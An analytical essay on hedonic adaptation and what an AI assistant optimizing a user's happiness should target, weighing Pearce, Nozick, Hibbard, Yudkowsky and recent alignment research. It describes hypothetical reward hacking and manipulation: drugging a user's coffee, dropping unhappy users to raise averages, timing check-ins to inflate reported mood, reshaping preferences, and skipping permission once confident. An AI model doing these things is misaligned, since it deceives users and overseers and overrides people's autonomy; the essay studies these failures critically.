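The British philosopher David Pearce thinks people should raise their set points. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) he argues that better circumstances can't make people lastingly happier, because they return to a level that their biology largely determines. He concludes that the only lasting cure for unhappiness is to change that biology, eventually through genetic engineering. Under his proposal, people would still have better and worse days and prefer some things to others, but even their bad days would feel good.

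Pearce's first step is too strong, because circumstances do make a lasting difference. Long unemployment and severe disability lower life satisfaction for years, and big lottery wins raised it for at least a decade. He could make the weaker claim that changing biology is the most effective way to raise wellbeing, and he may well be right about people who are miserable in good circumstances. His gradients of wellbeing also partly answer the worry about learning, because people would still feel the difference between a good choice and a bad one. In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, agents that got a small reward just for standing on a bare square stopped looking for food, but they started out expecting nothing from any square. An agent used to a high baseline might keep looking.

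Robert Nozick's experience machine is a common reply. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they want contact with something deeper than a man-made world. Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine. When he told them little about their life outside, about half wanted to stay. People may therefore resist plugging in partly because they are attached to the life they have.

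Nozick's experience machine is a stronger objection to stimulating the brain with electrodes than to Pearce's proposal to raise people's hedonic set points. With a higher set point, Ada would still have her real flat and friends, and would enjoy them more. Nozick also imagines a "transformation machine" that makes people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and thinks they would still want to live and not only be transformed. That objection doesn't apply to Pearce's proposal, because people would go on living their own lives.

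Yudkowsky rejects the idea that happiness is all that counts. In a 2007 essay, *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he considers a pill that gives the joy of scientific discovery without the discovery, and says he would make sure never to take it. In *Continuous Improvement* (2009), he discusses escaping the hedonic treadmill through a life that keeps getting better. If each year had to be 1% better than the last and required proportionally more resources, the resources needed per year would multiply by about 20,000 in a thousand years. Yudkowsky concludes that minds needing exponential growth would last only some thousands of years, even with a galaxy's resources. He is also wary of removing the treadmill altogether, since that comes close to tampering with boredom, which keeps people looking for new things.

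Autonomy is a stronger objection when the optimizer acts by itself. Pearce could offer Ada a drug and let her refuse it. An assistant that puts the same drug in her coffee has changed her without asking, and her approval afterwards is poor evidence that it did right, because the drug would make her approve whether or not she had good reason to object. Gene editing of embryos is harder to judge, because children can't consent to the edits, but they couldn't have consented to their unedited genes either.

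### Choosing people who are easily made happy

An assistant with many users can also raise its score by favoring those who adapt slowly. A user who adapts at a rate of 0.05 a month gets about 20 happiness-months from a better flat, while one who adapts at 0.2 a month gets about 5. Giving the flat to the first user is defensible, but the same rule would divert help from people whose depression keeps them from enjoying anything for long.

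A system that maximizes average happiness can also raise its score in a cruder way, by losing unhappy users. Suppose 100 users have an average happiness of 7, and ten of them are at 3. If those ten leave, the average rises to about 7.4, although nobody is any happier. A company could cause this by accident if unhappy people found its assistant tiresome. In 2001, Hibbard warned that maximizing average happiness might reward a machine for causing the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother gives the most attention to the child who needs it.

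In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) also worried that machines might modify people to make them easier to please, or create new people who already are. His solution is to judge every possible future by the values of the people alive now. Anyone the machine predicts will be dead gets the lowest score instead of being left out of the calculation, so killing unhappy people never raises the overall score.

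This is close to the initial reward, and it carries the risk of lock-in. Hibbard foresaw that people would come to regard a world run by their old values as a catastrophe, so he has the machine relearn everyone's values regularly. But Carroll and colleagues point out that relearning may not help someone a system has already influenced, since she may say she wants to stay as she is. Hibbard's rule removes the direct reward for making Ada easier to please before the next update, but it doesn't prevent influence that happens as a side effect of something else.

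### Altering the report

The last route changes the measurement of Ada's happiness without changing her feelings. The best-known argument about it began in 2006, when Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether Hibbard's machine, trained on smiling faces, would fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this scenario assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

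Yudkowsky answered in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*, that telling two things apart isn't the same as sorting them as the programmer would. The machine could distinguish a tiny smiley from a human smile, but its training pictures wouldn't determine whether it put both in the same category. He illustrated this with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to recognize camouflaged tanks but had learned to recognize cloudy weather, because all the photographs of tanks were taken on cloudy days. He added that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. While it was too weak to do that, it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would appear to work.

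*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* shares Hibbard's doubt that a superintelligent machine would reduce happiness to smileys, but accepts that learning systems exploit loopholes in their rewards. Both points seem about right. Today's language models can easily tell a smiley from a smiling person, so Hibbard was right about recognition. But a system can understand what people mean by happiness and still have been trained to increase something else. Yudkowsky's warning about weak systems is also useful in practice, because tests of an assistant that can't alter Ada's answers don't show what it would do if it could.

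An assistant can alter the report without being superintelligent. Suppose Ada feels like an 8 on one evening in three and a 5 on the others, so her true average is 6. An assistant that decides when to ask her can wait for the good evenings and record an average of 8. Over ten years, this adds 240 happiness-months to the recorded total, 24 times as much as the flat, even though Ada answers honestly every time. The developer can prevent this by fixing the question times in advance, but an assistant that knows those times can still arrange something pleasant just before each one.

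## What a system could optimize instead

Ada's assistant still needs a goal. Researchers and developers have suggested several alternatives to immediate approval and total happiness. Most of them correct one kind of drift but allow another.

### Waiting for the outcome

Anderson and colleagues want chatbot companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained for long-term wellbeing. The ordinary mode would remain for work such as coding and summarizing. In the new mode, the user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what she asks, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with her, or a coach that challenges her. Days or weeks later, the company would ask her whether she regretted what she did and whether she was making progress. It would use the answers at first only to evaluate the assistant, and later to train it if they proved valid.

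Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about another person's ambiguous romantic signals. Replying "They're probably just busy" once is harmless, but repeating it over several weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. Rating each reply separately will never penalize this pattern. The researchers describe three training signals that might, which require very different amounts of resources.

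The easiest targets to measure are per-turn markers, which are features of a single reply that psychologists connect with wellbeing. A reply might help the user live with uncertainty, invite her to consider the other person's view, or comfort her without endorsing her version of events. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) contains a scoring guide that shows what such a marker could look like. A user describes two options, one pleasant now and one clearly better in the long run. A judge model scores the reply 0 if it recommends the better option and 100 if it enthusiastically recommends the pleasant one, with a line such as "you deserve it". This works only if someone already knows which option is better, and nobody knows that when Ada is choosing between a brighter flat and more evenings with friends.

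A value model requires more resources. From the conversation so far, it predicts how things will turn out for the user. If it predicts a 6 before a reply and a 6.5 after it, the reply gets 0.5 points of credit. Done correctly, this doesn't change which behaviour scores best overall, because the intermediate predictions cancel when the credits are added up. Anderson and colleagues note that the method helps with credit assignment but doesn't determine which outcome a developer should want. The method also depends on eventually measuring the real outcome. If most users never answer the follow-up, a developer will be tempted to train on the predictions alone, and then a reply that wrongly raises the prediction gets as much credit as one that helps the user.

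The most demanding signal comes from comparing whole conversations and training the system to favour those that were followed by less regret or greater clarity. The developer doesn't have to work out which reply made the difference, but does have to wait for the outcomes, and two users' lives differ in many ways besides what the assistant told them.

Simulating outcomes could shorten the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that someone who rates advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself can make that guess too optimistic. In their method, a second language model simulates what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees this simulation before giving a rating, so the chatbot isn't rewarded for raising false hopes.

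In a test of the method, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot that knew things about the products that they didn't. Right after deciding, people rated a chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and one trained on simulated hindsight 3.69. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second.

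This is good evidence that hindsight discourages false promises, but not much evidence about adaptation, because people learned the outcome within the same session. To value Ada's flat correctly, the simulator would have to predict how her pleasure in it fades. If it overestimates how long effects last, as some language models did when forecasting a series of numbers, the simulated Ada will stay delighted with her flat much longer than the real Ada would.

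Collecting real follow-ups is possible too. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, watches for a sign that they have acted on it, and then asks whether they would change the rating. Eight people used it for two weeks, and it captured 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. The clearest change was in trust, and most revisions were downward, often because people had checked the advice against other sources. The sample is too small to establish much. The follow-ups also come early compared with the time adaptation takes. For example, a booking confirmation can trigger one before the holiday has started.

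### How long to wait

In the simple model with complete adaptation, 90% of the flat's initial effect is left after a month and 28% after a year. A follow-up a few weeks later would show the effects of the angry email to Ada's landlord, but very little of her getting used to the flat.

Waiting longer for a single answer creates the opposite error. After two years only 8% of the initial effect remains, so the flat would look nearly worthless, even though it would already have given Ada about 9.2 of its 10 happiness-months. The developer needs several follow-ups spread over the whole period, and has to add up the effects they measure instead of relying on the last one.

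A delayed measure is still a proxy. An assistant can reduce Ada's regret by never mentioning the flat she could have had, and it can improve her progress by talking her into easier goals. Delay removes the reward for flattery that wears off, but it gives the assistant more reason to change Ada in lasting ways, such as persuading her to stay at home, because those changes have more time to raise its score.

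That seems a good trade for today's chatbots, whose flattery is well documented, but it would be a worse one for an assistant that managed Ada's life for years and could plan over that time.

Anderson and colleagues answer several objections, including that long-term wellbeing is too noisy to measure. They reply that companies already train on engagement and retention, which also affect people's lives, and that nobody audits those effects. This is a fair criticism of current practice, but it doesn't reduce the noise. Detecting a small late effect takes many participants, so follow-ups will probably be useful for checking a finished model well before they are useful for training one.

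To protect privacy, they want the follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. The browser extension, for example, keeps browsing records on the user's computer unless she agrees to share those from a stated period.

They answer the charge of paternalism by pointing out that the user chooses the mode, gets a short reason whenever the assistant disagrees with her, and can overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want someone to audit those as well. A harder problem is that the people who most enjoy being agreed with are presumably the least likely to choose a coach.

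### Choosing things that last

An assistant could also correct its forecasts directly for adaptation. For each action, it would estimate how large the effect on happiness is at first, how fast it fades and how much of it never fades, then add up the effect over the months.

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, put adaptation into a model of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see next on a video or shopping site. A user's preferences *π* move a fixed fraction *γ* of the way back to a baseline *π̄* at every step:

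*πₜ₊₁* − *πₜ* = *γ*·(*π̄* − *πₜ*)

The drift is the same whatever the system recommends, so a recommender that used this equation alone could not learn that people tire of some things faster than others. Ada's assistant would need a separate rate for each kind of good. Laboratory studies collected by Curmei and colleagues suggest that these rates can differ greatly. Students' happiness with a sticker they had put on an everyday object fell by 4.5 points out of 100 in three days, while listeners' enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between the 10th and 60th seconds.

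For larger choices, the most useful distinction may be between what people do and what they have. In *Achieving Sustainable Gains in Happiness*, Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2006) found that people reported adapting less to changes in their activities than to changes in their circumstances. This favours evenings with friends over a new flat. However, people's reports of how far they have adapted depend on memory.

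Variety may be part of the reason. According to the hedonic adaptation prevention model, which Sheldon and Lyubomirsky tested in *The Challenge of Staying Happier* (2012), people adapt more slowly to experiences that keep changing. *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?* (Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues, 2024) examined the bank records of 527 British customers for this effect. Those who spread their spending on pleasures over more categories were more satisfied with their lives, but the correlation was only 0.12, so variety accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in satisfaction. Gladstone and colleagues point out that happiness may also cause variety, since people in a good mood try more things.

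In some research, buying experiences made people happier than buying possessions, partly because experiences bring people together. This is indirect evidence that friendship makes people happier, and it is weaker than evidence from a study that followed people for years after they gained or lost friends.

Suppose the evenings raise Ada's happiness by only 0.3 points at first, compared with 1 point for the flat, but she gets used to only half of that increase. Over ten years, the evenings give her 19.5 happiness-months and the flat gives her 10. The evenings' total takes almost five years to exceed the flat's, so an assistant that stopped counting after two years would choose the flat. The ranking also depends on the guess that half the effect lasts. If Ada adapted to the evenings completely, they would give her only 3 happiness-months.

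An assistant that can't measure lasting happiness might optimize for a label such as "varied" or "social" instead, but each label is another proxy. Gladstone and colleagues measure variety with a formula from ecology, −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of spending in category *i*. Someone who spends everything in one category scores 0, and someone who spends equally across four categories scores 1.39. If the assistant maximized this score for the people Ada sees, it would replace her old friends with a different group every week.

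Modeling adaptation accurately doesn't by itself make a system safe, either. A system that can predict how quickly Ada gets used to gains and losses can also calculate whether taking her flat away and giving it back would increase her happiness overall.

### Several measures, with limits

Using several measures makes it harder to succeed by inflating one of them, but combining them is difficult. Suppose Ada scores 6 out of 10 each for mood, life satisfaction and friendships. An assistant considers offering her entertainment so absorbing that her scores would become 10, 8 and 1. The ordinary average would rise from 6 to 6.3, but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, would fall from 6 to 4.3. An assistant that used the geometric mean would therefore reject the plan.

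*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric mean for this reason. Its benchmark has 1,229 questions about seven parts of a good life, including health, close relationships and character. Other language models judge the open-ended answers. The best of 28 models scored 72 out of 100. The benchmark tests what models write about flourishing, so a model can score well without improving anyone's life.

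A geometric mean penalizes lopsided results but doesn't rule them out. If the entertainment left Ada's friendships at 3 instead of 1, the mean would be 6.2, and the assistant would go ahead even though her friendship score would be halved. A minimum of 5 on each measure would prevent this. It would also prevent changes that push a score below 5 at first but help her later, such as training as a nurse in a new town where she knows nobody.

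Using several measures protects Ada much less if they share errors. If four measures have equal-sized, unrelated errors, averaging them cuts the error variance by 75%. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, averaging cuts it by only 37.5%. Mood, life satisfaction and regret are all measured from Ada's own answers, so anything that makes her answer more generously improves her scores on all three.

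A system can even improve two different measures by changing the person's tastes. Curmei and colleagues simulated users who came to like whatever they had recently seen. They compared a standard recommender with one that offered only content in the direction the user's tastes had just moved. The second did better on both engagement and diversity because it kept shifting users' tastes and so had new things to offer them. A developer who relied on those two measures would have chosen the more manipulative recommender.

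### Aims other than happiness

A system could protect people's capabilities instead of their feelings, since capabilities don't fade as people get used to them. Ada's ability to see her friends or smell smoke in her kitchen doesn't depend on how used to it she is. An assistant that protected such capabilities wouldn't give her the headache drug that destroys her sense of smell, even if she would stop minding the loss. But it would also count the full benefit of her bright flat every month for ten years, and might keep paying for light she no longer notices when she would rather have the money.

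The choice of goods can be disputed too. Hilliard and colleagues took six of their seven dimensions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regarded religious community as a path to flourishing and not as a component of it. They added the seventh, faith and spirituality, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture. If Ada isn't religious, training an assistant on this benchmark would push it to improve her faith and spirituality, which she doesn't want.

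In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) proposes that machines support people in pursuing their own growth, and uses a simulated world to show how this differs from optimizing for engagement. An agent wanders over a grid looking for ways to meet five needs, from shelter to self-realization, and its satisfaction of each need decays over time. Every source has a salience, which determines how attractive it is, and a rate at which it meets the need. In the friendly version of the world, more attractive sources also meet needs faster. The hostile version adds sources of belonging that are more attractive but work more slowly, as a social media feed might.

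The agent stays at a source until its need is met or a more basic need becomes urgent. If an ordinary source supplies 10% of what the agent needs per step, the agent can leave after 10 steps, but a source that supplies 2% keeps it there for up to 50. A designer who measured engagement would prefer the second source, though the agent gets no more from it and has less time for its higher needs. Lehman claims only that a model of people should allow for their wanting things that don't satisfy them, not that people work exactly like this agent.

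Optimizing for growth can go wrong too. An assistant rewarded for Ada's growth might sign her up for evening classes when she wants a rest. *Positive Alignment* tries to avoid this by letting users and communities define flourishing. It accepts that some people will want an assistant that just follows instructions, and it distinguishes guidance people have agreed to from goals that others set for them.

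Because long-term data are scarce, *Positive Alignment* also suggests early markers of flourishing, such as whether a conversation leaves the user feeling more autonomous, more competent or closer to others. These markers again rely on how the user feels, and flattery makes people feel competent, while a friendly chatbot makes them feel close to someone. A better suggestion is to check whether the assistant helps a user finish a task while building the skill to do it alone next time. The assistant could test this a year later by seeing how much help Ada needs with her pension forms, without asking how she feels.

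### What developers say they want

Some developers now write similar aims into their policies. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It should not flatter her or encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in her interest. Reliance is acceptable if she would endorse it on reflection. For example, a user who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if she has said she wants to improve, Claude should take that into account. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives.

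In Ada's case, this would rule out the daily compliments and probably the campaign to keep her at home. It helps less with choosing between the flat and the evenings, because it relies mainly on the model's judgment, and judging well still requires a forecast. One of the document's aims is for people to leave a conversation feeling better off. This is a reasonable description of a good friend, but using it as a training target would mean optimizing a closing rating. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document.

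OpenAI similarly said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It also said that it looks at whether users return, as a sign that the product is useful. This measures retention, so an assistant that made Ada sad to leave would still look useful.

### Asking Ada

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should be uncertain about what people want, which gives it a reason to ask them and to let them stop it. Suppose the assistant estimates that a move is equally likely to give Ada 10 happiness-months or to take away 8, because she might miss her neighbours. If it moves her without asking, the expected gain is 1. If it asks, and Ada knows whether the move would be good for her, she agrees only when it would be, and the expected gain is 5.

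Ada doesn't have to be a perfect judge for this to work. If she is right with probability *p* in either case, asking yields 5*p* − 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 when she is right more than about 56% of the time.

The calculation covers one decision at a time and treats her mistakes as random, but mistakes about adaptation tend to go in one direction. If Ada overestimates how long she will enjoy things that are easy to picture, she will approve the flat and turn down the evenings, and asking her again won't help. The assistant could first tell her how earlier tenants felt after a year, but it would then be influencing the answer it was supposed to defer to.

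Ada will also get tired of questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants on simulated users who want something they haven't fully explained. One version can ask a fixed number of questions. Another faces a user who may lose patience at any moment, which should teach it to ask the most valuable questions first. The more of the user's intent an assistant recovers, the higher its reward. This training would help Ada's assistant book a restaurant, but better questions wouldn't correct her forecast about the flat.

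Deference also weakens as the assistant becomes more confident. After five years of data, it may conclude that it knows better than Ada what she will enjoy, and that it gains nothing by asking her. If it is wrong, it will act on the mistake without checking with her. Designers who want Ada to keep control therefore need to make the assistant always get her permission for large decisions, whatever it expects her to say.

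### Ruling out some methods

The most direct response to an assistant that changes Ada or her answers is to forbid those changes. A designer could do this in the scoring step by counting only the gains that come through her circumstances. Suppose an evening is worth 6 and Ada, told the truth, would expect a 6. If the assistant tells her to expect a 4, the evening beats her expectation by 2 points. The designer has the system calculate her happiness as if she had heard the honest forecast, so the assistant can't raise its score by lying to her.

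This requires a model that can separate the effects of Ada's circumstances from the effects of her expectations, which is hard even in a controlled experiment. A blanket ban on affecting expectations or preferences is also impossible to obey. An honest assistant lowers Ada's expectations when it tells her a restaurant is bad, and introducing her to a new friend may change what she likes to do. A strict ban would rule out much of what a good therapist does.

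Narrower rules are easier to keep. The assistant could be allowed to tell Ada anything true that she would want to know, but not to time the news for effect. If she wishes she felt like going out, it could be allowed to help her change that preference, but only if she asked beforehand, not if she merely approved afterwards. Such rules still leave gaps, because a recommender could learn through trial and error to change people's tastes without containing any instruction to do so that an inspector could find and delete.

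A ban on influencing reports is the most practical, because the designer can enforce much of it by having a separate service collect them. The service could ask Ada how she feels at times the assistant can't predict, and not show the assistant her individual answers. The assistant could then no longer wait for her good evenings or arrange a treat just before each question. It could still make her more generous in all her answers, for instance by reminding her every morning how bad the old flat was. If that also made her enjoy the new flat more, it would be hard to say whether the assistant had broken the rule.
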